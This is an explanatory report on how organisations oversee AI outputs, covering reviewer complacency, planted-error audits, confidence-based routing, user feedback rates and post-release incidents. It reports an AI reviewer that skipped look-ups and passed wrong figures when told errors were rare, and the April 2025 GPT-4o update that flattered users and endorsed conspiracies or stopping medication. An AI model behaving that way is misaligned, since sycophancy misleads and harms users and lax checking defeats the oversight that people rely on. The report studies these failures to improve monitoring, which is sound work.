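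This improvement only saves her time. In both cases, about 85 drafts in 10,000 leave her desk with a mistake. That number falls only once the system's error rate drops below the threshold, at which point she stops checking altogether.

A wrongful refusal harms the applicant rather than the caseworker. If a missed error takes up only an hour of the caseworker's own time, the same formula gives a threshold of 10 per cent, so she won't check a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. She may also underestimate the error rate. If she believes the system is wrong in one case in 200 when it is actually wrong in one in 20, she again has no reason to check, and all 500 errors go through.

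Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result with a model of people who divide limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. People who overrate the AI can cut their effort so much that a better system produces worse joint results. If they underrate it, joint results still improve as the system does, but more slowly.

Both models assume that people calculate, but users' own accounts in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) fit the prediction. Participants said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile, and one started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People who keep checking may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on how much AI output people can take responsibility for, cites research in which human inspectors missed a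 disproportionate share of rare targets.

Lijo tested part of the model, but on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. It could look up any figure, at a cost stated in its instructions. In one set of 40 briefs, 30 per cent contained a planted error. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when Lijo told it the true rate, but it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs when told that only 3 per cent had errors.

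The reviewer had looked up nothing in 29 of those 40 briefs. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so its mistakes came from not looking. An instruction to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped. This is weak evidence about caseworkers, who aren't given set prices for checking and for missing errors, but it is relevant to agencies that plan to have one AI system check another.

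### Planting known errors

An agency can test whether its caseworkers still check the AI's recommendations by planting errors among the real ones. Suppose supervisors alter 200 recommendations in a month and the caseworkers catch 80. The estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to distinguish a fairly good team from a poor one. The agency also needs recommendations that experts have already confirmed as correct, so that it can estimate how often caseworkers wrongly reverse them.

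Planting errors can also give people a reason to check the AI's answers. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider an employer who pays workers according to the accuracy of their final answers. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a worker who accepts everything already earns nearly the full amount, so careful checking adds almost nothing to her pay. They prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the minimum payment needed to sustain a given effort grows in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. The payment is therefore five times as high at an error rate of 1 per cent as at 5 per cent. More complex pay formulas slow this growth but can't stop it.

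Their remedy is to plant a known share of errors and pay workers a bonus for each one they catch. The reward for checking then depends on the size of the bonus and the share of planted errors, however accurate the system is. The proof assumes that workers know all the odds and maximise their pay. It also leaves out false overrides, where a caseworker overrides a correct decision, although a bonus could encourage caseworkers to override anything that looks slightly odd. An agency that paid one would need to count false overrides too.

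The quality of the result depends on which errors the agency plants. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in quantity but may not resemble the system's natural mistakes. Reused mistakes are realistic, but the agency must have collected enough of them, and they include only errors that somebody noticed.

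Omissions are especially easy to forget when designing such a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. A human caseworker faces the same difficulty when a recommendation fails to mention the applicant's disabled child.

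*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers a sensible way to test reviewers. It planted eight defects in an AI's data analysis and had 20 people review it. Five defects were visible in the text, while the other three could be found only by checking a claim against its evidence. At the agency, a recommendation with an absurd monthly income would test whether caseworkers read the screen, and one with a plausible but wrong income would test whether they open the payslip.

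A catch rate can also go out of date when the supplier changes the software. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) imagines a set of legal research tools. The weaker tools invent citations, which any reviewer catches, while the stronger ones leave out an important case, which a reviewer can't tell from reading the output. An average catch rate of 90 per cent across all the tools would overstate the share of errors that lawyers catch from the best ones. The agency should therefore repeat its test after a major update.

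The direct workload is moderate. Reviewing 200 planted cases at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, and supervisors need time to prepare them. The agency must also stop every planted refusal before the letter goes out, so old or invented cases are safer than altered live ones.

### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own view. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of oversight in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that a person who reads the machine's conclusion first tends to adopt its assumptions and overlook what it missed. Ghanem leaves it to future experiments to test the hypothesis that this order affects how many mistakes the person and the machine share.

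*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance by withholding information or asking for a judgement first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

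A milder version asks people to examine the AI's assumptions instead of solving the whole problem first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that this reduced overreliance in a writing task without increasing participants' mental load. Participants said a design based on "what if" questions was more helpful, but it worked less consistently. An agency that chose a design by asking its caseworkers which was more helpful might therefore choose the less reliable one.

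In the full version, the caseworker has to decide each case from scratch, so the agency loses most of the time the software was meant to save. It could also increase false overrides. Suppose a caseworker working alone gets 80 per cent of approvals and refusals right, the software gets 95 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 2,300 of 10,000 cases, and the software will be right in 1,900 of those. If the caseworker always kept her first answer, the agency would make 2,000 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it used the software alone. Her first answer is therefore much more useful as a reason to reopen the file when the two disagree than as the final decision.

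A quicker compromise would be to hide only the system's figures for the facts that matter most. The caseworker could enter the monthly income from the payslip before the system displayed its own figure. This would take perhaps a minute and would expose the payslip error, though it wouldn't help with a mistake elsewhere in the file.

### Putting the source beside the answer

Explanations of AI decisions have a mixed record, and research cited in *AI Watchdog* suggests why. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a caseworker can find an error in an applicant's recorded income in seconds if the system shows a picture of the payslip beside it. A paragraph on why the income disqualifies the applicant gives the caseworker more to read but nothing to compare it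 with.

In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find is one of the few changes that reduce the number getting through while people are still checking. Cutting the average search from five minutes to one lowers the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.17 per cent, so about 17 errors in 10,000 get past a well-informed worker instead of 85.

Better displays don't always have this effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. People missed small but important errors when they saw a long record of the steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The writing experiment may have had a different result because it made people examine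 the assumptions themselves, whereas this display listed the assumptions for them.

Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. For a caseworker, "compare this figure with the payslip" is a better instruction than "verify the recommendation".

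Linking each figure to its source requires work from the supplier and does little to help reviewers notice omissions. If the software never read the applicant's letter about her rent, no figure on the screen will link to it. The display would also need to list the documents that the software did not use.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two caseworkers should catch more errors than one, but the gain depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose each catches 40 per cent of errors, and the two make their mistakes independently. The table shows how many of 10,000 decisions would be wrong. If nobody reviewed the recommendations, 500 would be.

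| Who can override the system | Each wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs | Each wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 395 | 585 |
| Either of two reviewers | 369 | 741 |
| Both reviewers must agree | 421 | 429 |

Letting either reviewer override the system catches more errors but adds the second person's false overrides to the first's. This rule doubles the agency's staff time to avoid 26 wrong decisions when reviewers are careful, and makes matters considerably worse when they are less careful. Requiring both reviewers to agree on an override nearly eliminates false overrides but misses most of the system's errors. Sending disagreements to a third, more experienced person could work better than either rule if that person has time to study them.

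It is also optimistic to assume that reviewers miss errors independently. Ghanem draws on a model from the 1980s in which separate checkers fail on the same cases because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the agency's 500 errors are easy, so that each caseworker catches 80 per cent of them, and the other half are too well hidden for anyone to catch. Each caseworker still catches 40 per cent overall, but two together now miss 260 errors, compared with 180 if their misses were independent. If either can override the output and each independently makes 1 per cent of correct outputs wrong, the total number of errors rises to 449, which is worse than with one reviewer.

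A second person therefore helps most when she can see something the first cannot. One caseworker might check the documents while the other calls the applicant. Hiding the first person's decision from the second also helps, because she then can't simply defer to it. The same applies to the EU's two-person check of biometric matches. So far the case for these arrangements rests mostly on calculations like the one above, so experiments in benefits or lending would be valuable.

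### Limiting the caseload

If the agency has four caseworkers who each work 150 hours a month, it has 600 hours for review, or 3.6 minutes for each of 10,000 applications. If every review had to last at least ten minutes, they could handle only 3,600. That limit wouldn't give the caseworkers more time, but it would stop the agency from claiming that people reviewed 10,000 files when they could only have glanced at most of them.

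How long a review should take depends on what the reviewer must check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one state's experience with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. Experienced caseworkers took less than 5 minutes to check only the income in a case, and a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. Ten minutes is therefore plausible for the benefits agency, though a disputed disability claim could take far longer.

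The experiments described here don't show how many errors a cap would prevent. Too little time clearly makes some checks impossible, but a caseworker with ten minutes may still accept the recommendation after one minute. Ghanem argues that the time allowed for a decision should exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. To monitor this, Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed, and separately testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.

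Buying a more accurate system may not reduce the work people have to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. For 10,000 cases a month at ten minutes per review, the difference is 160 hours a month. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that some human work grows with the number of outputs an organisation accepts, however accurate they are, because a person must still act on them and answer for them.

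### Sending only some cases to people

An agency with 600 hours can properly review 3,600 cases and leave the rest to the software. The number of errors it corrects depends on which cases it picks. If it chooses at random, the 3,600 cases will contain about 180 of the 500 errors. If caseworkers catch 40 per cent of those errors and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct outputs they review, 462 wrong decisions will remain. If the chosen cases instead contain 325 of the errors, the total falls to 403. That is close to the 395 that would remain if caseworkers reviewed every case, and it takes little more than a third of the time.

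Many organisations hope to make this selection using the system's own confidence. The software gives each answer a confidence score, and a person reviews the cases with low scores. This works if wrong answers tend to get low scores. It would fail in the payslip example, because the inflated income would look far above the limit and the software would refuse the applicant with high confidence. Low scores would go to borderline incomes, so caseworkers would never see the worst errors.

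*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, shows how much the result can depend on technical choices that a manager might never see. Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, with eight versions of the setup that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. Each version's labels matched those of human coders between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the time.

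Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any label with a score below 0.99 to a person. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, depending on the setup. The default setup flagged 36.0 per cent, including roughly two-thirds of the labels that differed from the coders'. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent, because nearly all the scores were close to one, even for labels that differed from the coders'. Almost none of the errors would have been sent for review in that setup.

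The low figure may partly reflect how Yorke extracted the score. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the procedure may read the probability at a point before the final answer, so the number might not measure confidence in that answer. The result is still relevant to an agency, which could make the same mistake when it sets up its own system. But the study doesn't establish that step-by-step reasoning makes models overconfident. It also didn't test reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged errors people would have corrected.

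Running several versions of one model and sending disagreements to a person has a similar weakness, because the versions can easily share a mistake. All eight setups gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, and 191 of those labels differed from the human coders'. Those 191 cases make up about half of the default setup's apparent errors, and none would have reached a person. The coders may have been wrong about some of them, since a question about a women's refuge can reasonably count as either crime or social welfare.

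An agency can instead exempt a type of case after it has checked enough examples. If experts examine about 300 randomly chosen cases of that type and find no errors, the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. For a limit of 0.85 per cent, the threshold in Lijo's example, they must examine 352 cases without finding an error. If they find even one, the agency must check more cases. The result applies only to that type of case and that version of the software, and the agency would still need to audit exempted cases at random to notice later faults.

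### A simulation of AI-assisted checks on food assistance

Chohlas-Wood simulated a different method of selection, in which an AI tool points to a specific possible error for a person to check. The simulation covered a second check of caseworkers' decisions before SNAP benefits are paid, so the AI would help review human decisions rather than make the original ones. American states have a strong reason to want a tool like this, because from October 2027 a state whose SNAP payment errors reach 6 per cent of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits.

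Chohlas-Wood calculated what would happen under three review strategies, using real errors that government auditors had found in 2024. No AI tool read any files in the study. In the first strategy, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In the second, AI flags particular discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. The third combines the two. Reviewers use the risk ranking to decide which flags to check first, then search cases without flags.

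Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent, the combined strategy brought 26 below it, risk ranking alone brought 25 and AI flags alone brought 19. Risk ranking typically took about seven times as much review time as the combined strategy where both could get below 6 per cent. AI flags alone worked quickly in California but couldn't get Massachusetts below 6 per cent, because too many of its errors involved information that the tool was assumed not to detect, such as a job that an applicant never mentioned and that therefore leaves no discrepancy in the file.

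Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it can detect, that 80 per cent of its flags are right, and that a reviewer takes five minutes per flag and corrects 80 per cent of the real errors. At that rate, a reviewer makes nearly eight corrections an hour. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes in the simulation and succeeds half the time if there is an error. Even if every part checked contained an error, a reviewer would correct only three parts an hour. The combined strategy remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions. That supports the calculation but can't show whether a real tool would perform as well as assumed.

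The assumptions also leave out false overrides. They include the five minutes a reviewer spends on a wrong flag, but not the possibility that she might trust the tool and change a correct payment. The data cover only households that received benefits and qualified for them, so people whom a state wrongly refused do not appear. A state could therefore reach its payment target with this method without reducing wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to people waiting for a decision on their applications.

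## How often do users report the failures of AI tools?

An organisation has to pay to look for problems by planting errors or timing its reviewers, but user reports cost it very little because users already see the tool's output in the course of their work. How far it can rely on those reports depends on how many of the failures users report.

Several things have to happen before a failure serves as a warning. The tool gives a wrong or useless answer, and the user notices. She then reports it. Finally, someone at the deployer or the provider has to read the report and recognise that it describes a fault. The number of reports to expect is:

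expected reports = uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The last factor is the chance that a user reports a failure she has already noticed.

Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers a chatbot that answers questions about benefit rules. They use it 10,000 times a month and it fails 2 per cent of the time. They notice 20 per cent of the failures and report 5 per cent of those they notice. The agency will receive 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 2 reports for 200 failures, a report rate of 1 per cent. Of the other 198 failures, the caseworkers missed 160 and noticed 38 but did not report them. These illustrative figures show that the report rate can be much lower than either the share of failures noticed or the share of noticed failures reported, because it is the product of the two.

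The report rate can't exceed the chance that a user notices a failure. Even if the agency's caseworkers reported every failure they noticed, the agency would receive 40 reports and would not hear about the other 160 failures.

Such small numbers are also a poor guide to trends. If caseworkers report independently of one another, an agency that expects two reports a month will receive none in about one month in seven. If an update doubled the failures to 400, the agency would expect four reports but would still receive two or fewer about a quarter of the time. A manager who sees two reports in March and two in April therefore can't tell whether the chatbot's failures have doubled.

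### Ratings in two hospitals

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant built into the electronic health records of a US academic medical centre. Staff could ask it to summarise a patient's history, for example, then rate the answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. Between 1 September 2025 and 11 April 2026, they rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6 per cent.

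Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, used the assistant often but seldom rated it. Registered nurses gave feedback at a much higher rate, and primary care departments and inpatient wards also rated more than average. After the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and test queries, 878 ratings remained. Nurses gave 189 of these and residents only 21.

If the assistant did badly on a task that mainly residents gave it, the ratings would contain little sign of the problem. The hospital's average also depends partly on which staff rate answers. Nurse practitioners gave a thumbs-down to 17 per cent of the answers they rated, compared with 69 per cent among patient flow coordinators. These groups ask the assistant different questions and may have different standards, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes to the gap.

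Users at a university hospital in Brussels rated a smaller share of an AI assistant's responses as the tool became routine. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians rated 47 of 815 eligible responses (5.8 per cent), 25 positively and 22 negatively. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it and rated 190 responses, less than 1 per cent of the total.

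Griot and colleagues think the pilot figure was high because the participants were volunteers who knew they were being studied. That seems likely, and it is a reason to distrust feedback rates from any short trial with enthusiasts. An agency that planned its monitoring around the pilot's 5.8 per cent would have received less than a fifth of the ratings it expected.

They also suggest that most physicians stayed silent because doctors are busy, the software doesn't require ratings, and a good enough answer gives them no reason to make the extra clicks. Physicians wrote comments with 13 of the 22 negative ratings but only five of the 25 positive ones, which fits the idea that people make the effort mainly when something annoys them. But the hospital didn't ask the silent physicians for their reasons. Five of the 28 physicians also gave up on the assistant after trying it, and people who stop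 using a tool stop sending feedback about it.

The Brussels ratings also show how an organisation can receive a report of a failure and not recognise it. One physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had transcribed a surgical procedure wrongly. Another gave a thumbs-up and chose "accurate information" as the reason, then explained that the assistant had recommended a precaution against bone loss that made no sense for the patient's drug. A dashboard that counted only thumbs would record both as successes. Three of the 22 thumbs-down ratings came with neither a reason nor a comment, so the project team had to guess what had gone wrong.

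### From a feedback rate to a report rate

The American figure of 1.6 per cent covers all feedback, not just reports of failures. Two-thirds of the 878 ratings the researchers kept were positive, and most of the interactions may have been satisfactory.

The number of thumbs-down ratings is closer to what a safety team wants to know. If the same proportions held for all 1,196 ratings, staff at the American hospital gave a thumbs-down in about one interaction in 190. In Brussels, users sent 20,225 messages after the pilot and gave 100 negative ratings, or about one for every 200 messages. At that rate, the benefits agency would receive about 50 thumbs-down ratings for its 10,000 uses, compared with the two reports in the example.

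The share of failures that those 50 thumbs-downs represent depends on how many times the chatbot failed. If it failed 200 times and each thumbs-down marked a separate failure, caseworkers reported 25 per cent of its failures. If it failed 1,000 times, they reported 5 per cent. Some thumbs-downs will be about something other than a failure, such as a correct answer that was too long, which lowers both figures. Neither hospital counted the assistant's failures independently of the ratings, so nobody can calculate what share of them users reported.

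A random audit would provide an estimate of the missing count. Suppose experts at the agency examine 1,000 of the month's 10,000 answers and find 20 failures. The best estimate for the whole month is 200, though the true number could plausibly be between about 120 and 310. Someone also has to read the 50 thumbs-downs and decide how many mark real failures. If 30 do, users reported about 15 per cent of failures (30 of 200), with a plausible range of 10 to 25 per cent.

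Even that figure wouldn't show why failures went unreported. Caseworkers may not notice errors, or may notice them and say nothing, and these are different problems for an agency. To distinguish them, the agency would have to show caseworkers some of the failures they didn't report and ask whether they had seen anything wrong at the time.

### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Researchers can also look for signs of trouble in what users type. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting the collectors publish the conversations without their names. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) drew a random sample of 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, after excluding immediate refusals and conversations with explicit or adversarial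 content.

They had three AI models go through each conversation turn by turn and mark signals such as a factual error by ChatGPT or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then read a summary of those signals and decided whether the conversation contained a failure. It called a failure visible if the user had reacted to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or repeating the request, and invisible otherwise. Conversations with both kinds of failure went into a mixed category.

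| Result | Conversations | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Any failure | 62,557 | 100% |

Sixty-three per cent of the conversations contained some kind of failure, and in roughly four-fifths of those the user gave no sign of it. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system relying on complaints, corrections and angry language would catch only 12 per cent of failures. That figure is slightly too low, because the users in the mixed conversations also reacted to something. Such a system could flag up to 21 per cent of the failed conversations, although it would miss part of what went wrong in some of them.

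The most common pattern among the invisible failures was the "walkaway", in which the user stopped writing before the problem was solved. In another common pattern, ChatGPT gave a plausible answer to a question slightly different from the one the user had asked. In a third, it stated something false with complete confidence and the user accepted it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users often have the expertise to spot a mistake and can test the answer by running the code.

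These patterns belong to different steps of the reporting formula. A user who accepts a confident falsehood hasn't noticed the failure, while one who walks away may have noticed it and decided that arguing with a chatbot was a waste of time. The 79 per cent combines the two, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures users overlook. Subtracting it from 100 per cent doesn't give the report rate either, because a user who types "that's wrong, try again" has made a failure visible but hasn't reported it unless somebody at the provider reads the conversation.

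There are also reasons to be careful with the numbers. AI models did all the large-scale tagging, and Potts and Sudhof measured how often two of them agreed. On 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict 94 per cent of the time when both worked from the summary of signals. When they read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86 per cent, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Two models working from the same summary will naturally agree more, even if the summary is mistaken. The researchers reviewed samples by hand while they developed the categories, but they don't report how often the final tags matched the verdicts of human experts. They also define failure broadly, including accurate answers that missed what the user wanted.

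Conversation length is a bigger problem for the 79 per cent figure. In 63 per cent of the sample, the user sent one message and ChatGPT replied once. These users had no later turn in which to complain, so a failure in their conversations is invisible almost by definition. Among conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share was 50 per cent. That figure is the better guide to how people behave when they can object, though people who keep writing may differ from those who stop.

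The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 also made many more mistakes than current ones. To see whether the pattern would persist, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-turn exchanges from WildChat and had four newer models answer the same messages. The failure rate dropped from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent for the new ones, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

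The drop is good evidence that the newer models fail less often on old questions, although Claude Opus 4.6 was grading its own answers among others. The second result means very little because no user read the new answers or could react to them, so even obvious failures would have been classed as invisible. It is still unclear whether people notice more or fewer of a chatbot's mistakes today than they did in 2023. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, but their users have had more practice.

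### Do users notice errors at all?

Researchers have planted errors for ordinary users as well as for appointed reviewers. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. Learners could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every answer had a report button beneath it, and the researchers told participants to use it and paid them a small bonus for doing so.

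Even under these conditions, the 177 participants had on average only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error, according to the university's press release, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025). The errors lowered learners' scores on related practice problems to 25 to 30 per cent, compared with 60 to 66 per cent in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

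Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner knows too little for a conflict to arise. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while those with little experience of chatbots and those whose first language wasn't English reported fewer. A provider that relied on user reports would therefore receive the fewest from some of the users who most needed help.

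The 15 per cent depends on both noticing errors and reporting them. Participants had instructions, a button and a bonus for reporting, so they probably never noticed most of the errors that went unreported. Li and colleagues did find that most participants struggled to detect the errors. In ordinary use people aren't paid to report errors, so the report rate for errors of this kind would presumably be even lower.

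Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, came closer to measuring the two steps separately. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York, each with a list of fixed requirements. Each participant saw three plans proposed by an AI assistant, two of which each broke one requirement. In one task, the user needed a smart lock fitted within a week, but the assistant's plan would take two weeks. Participants could mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant. At the end, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

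Participants saw 360 faulty plans and said they had noticed the specific mistake in 162 of them, or 45 per cent. They named it in their written request in 72 per cent of those cases. For another 84 plans, they said they had suspected something was wrong without knowing what, and they almost never named the mistake in their requests. Asking users to describe the error on a feedback form will miss vague doubts like these, which may be justified.

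In 24 per cent of the cases where participants said they had noticed the problem, they hadn't marked the faulty paragraph for change. They may have thought the problem unimportant, or they may have overestimated in hindsight how much they had noticed.

Both main figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday life. Participants had instructions to compare each plan with the requirements shown beside it. They were then asked what they wanted changed, so a complaint took little extra effort, and they could make it to the assistant they were already using rather than to a company's help desk. The mistakes were also fairly easy to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error, which required comparing the answer with its source.

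The experiment mainly tested what happens when an assistant asks clarifying questions before it answers, as many now do. Half of the participants answered two such questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied and felt better understood than the others, but they spent less time reading the plans and accepted 52 per cent of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They were also less likely to name a mistake about a topic the assistant had asked about (23 per cent) than one about another topic (37 per cent). A provider that added clarifying questions could therefore see complaints fall and satisfaction rise, and wrongly conclude that its answers had become more accurate.

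The type of error also affects whether users notice it. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a 2025 analysis of AI-written feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily identify from convincing ones that they can hardly detect. A student whom the software marks wrong for writing "0.30€" when the model answer is "30 cents" will soon see that the software is mistaken, but she may believe a fluent, incorrect explanation of a statistical concept. The researchers based this distinction on their own reading of the feedback and didn't test what students noticed.

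A tool's design can help somewhat. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot's answers were shorter. A warning on every answer doesn't help learners decide which ones to check, but a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty did make people less likely to adopt its wrong answers. Its effects on their learning were mixed.

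The table applies the experimental figures to the agency's 200 failures to give some idea of how widely the number of reports could vary. The 5 per cent row corresponds to the one person in 21 who spotted a factual error, and the 45 per cent row to the share of people who noticed broken requirements. The 20 per cent chance of noticing and the 5 per cent chance of reporting come from the illustration above.

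| Chance of noticing | Reports if users report 5% of what they notice | Reports if users report 72% of what they notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 7 |
| 20% | 2 | 29 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 65 |

The same 200 failures could thus produce anything from no reports in most months to about 65. The right-hand column applies only if somebody asks users after every answer what they want changed, which few workplaces would tolerate. The 5 per cent in the left-hand column is a guess, because none of these studies measured how often people report, unprompted, the errors they notice.

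### The comparison with drug side effects

Researchers have measured under-reporting in medicine for much longer. In many countries, doctors can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national scheme. Researchers have compared the number of reports with the number of side effects found by more thorough monitoring, an independent count that the hospital studies of AI lack. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94 per cent.

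That is a report rate of 6 per cent, or 12 reports for the agency's 200 failures. The rate was 15 per cent among the statistics learners, and participants in the planning experiment named about a third of the planted mistakes. Those experiments prompted people to speak up, whereas the drug studies mostly reflect doctors' ordinary practice, so 6 per cent is probably a more realistic starting point for a tool in daily use.

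Drug side-effect reporting is only a starting point for estimating how often users report AI failures, because the two kinds of reporting differ in ways that have opposite effects on reporting rates. AI failures should be easier to report, since a thumbs-down takes a second and a side-effect report takes a doctor several minutes. But they can be harder to notice. A patient with a bad rash has a symptom that sends her back to the doctor, who has the training to suspect the drug. A caseworker who gets a wrong but plausible answer about a benefit rule has no such sign of a problem, so she applies the rule and closes the file without reporting an error.

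## Which failures does user feedback reveal, and which does it miss?

A provider can learn about a fault even when few of the affected users report it. If a chatbot gives a million people a bad answer and one in a thousand complains, the provider receives 1,000 complaints. Such complaints have exposed or confirmed faults that providers' own tests had missed.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

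OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This behaviour in chatbots is usually called *sycophancy*. Users soon complained online. In some of their examples, ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories, as Dai, Raji and colleagues recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026).

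OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix therefore came about three days after the release began, and the full fix after about five.

The internal tests had mostly looked good. OpenAI had run the model on its standard test questions and given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to run before release. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model. The later complaints confirmed what some people inside the company had already suspected.

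Dai and colleagues think public complaints worked here because the problem suited social media, since it seemed to affect everybody and anyone could produce a funny or shocking example. Enough people posted about it for OpenAI to notice, even without a formal reporting system. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of public posts from that of its own usage data, so it's hard to know how much longer OpenAI would have taken without the posts.

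A fault that affects only a few people, or that looks unremarkable in a screenshot, would get much less attention. Sycophancy can also go unreported, because someone who asks whether her partner is being unreasonable, and is told that he is, has little reason to complain. In a passage that the blogger Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of the conversations about spirituality that it studied and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

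### Six weeks of trouble with Claude

Anthropic took longer to recognise a set of faults in Claude. Users first reported worse answers in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, about three weeks later, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It had identified the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September, and declared the incident over on 17 September, about six weeks after the first reports, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

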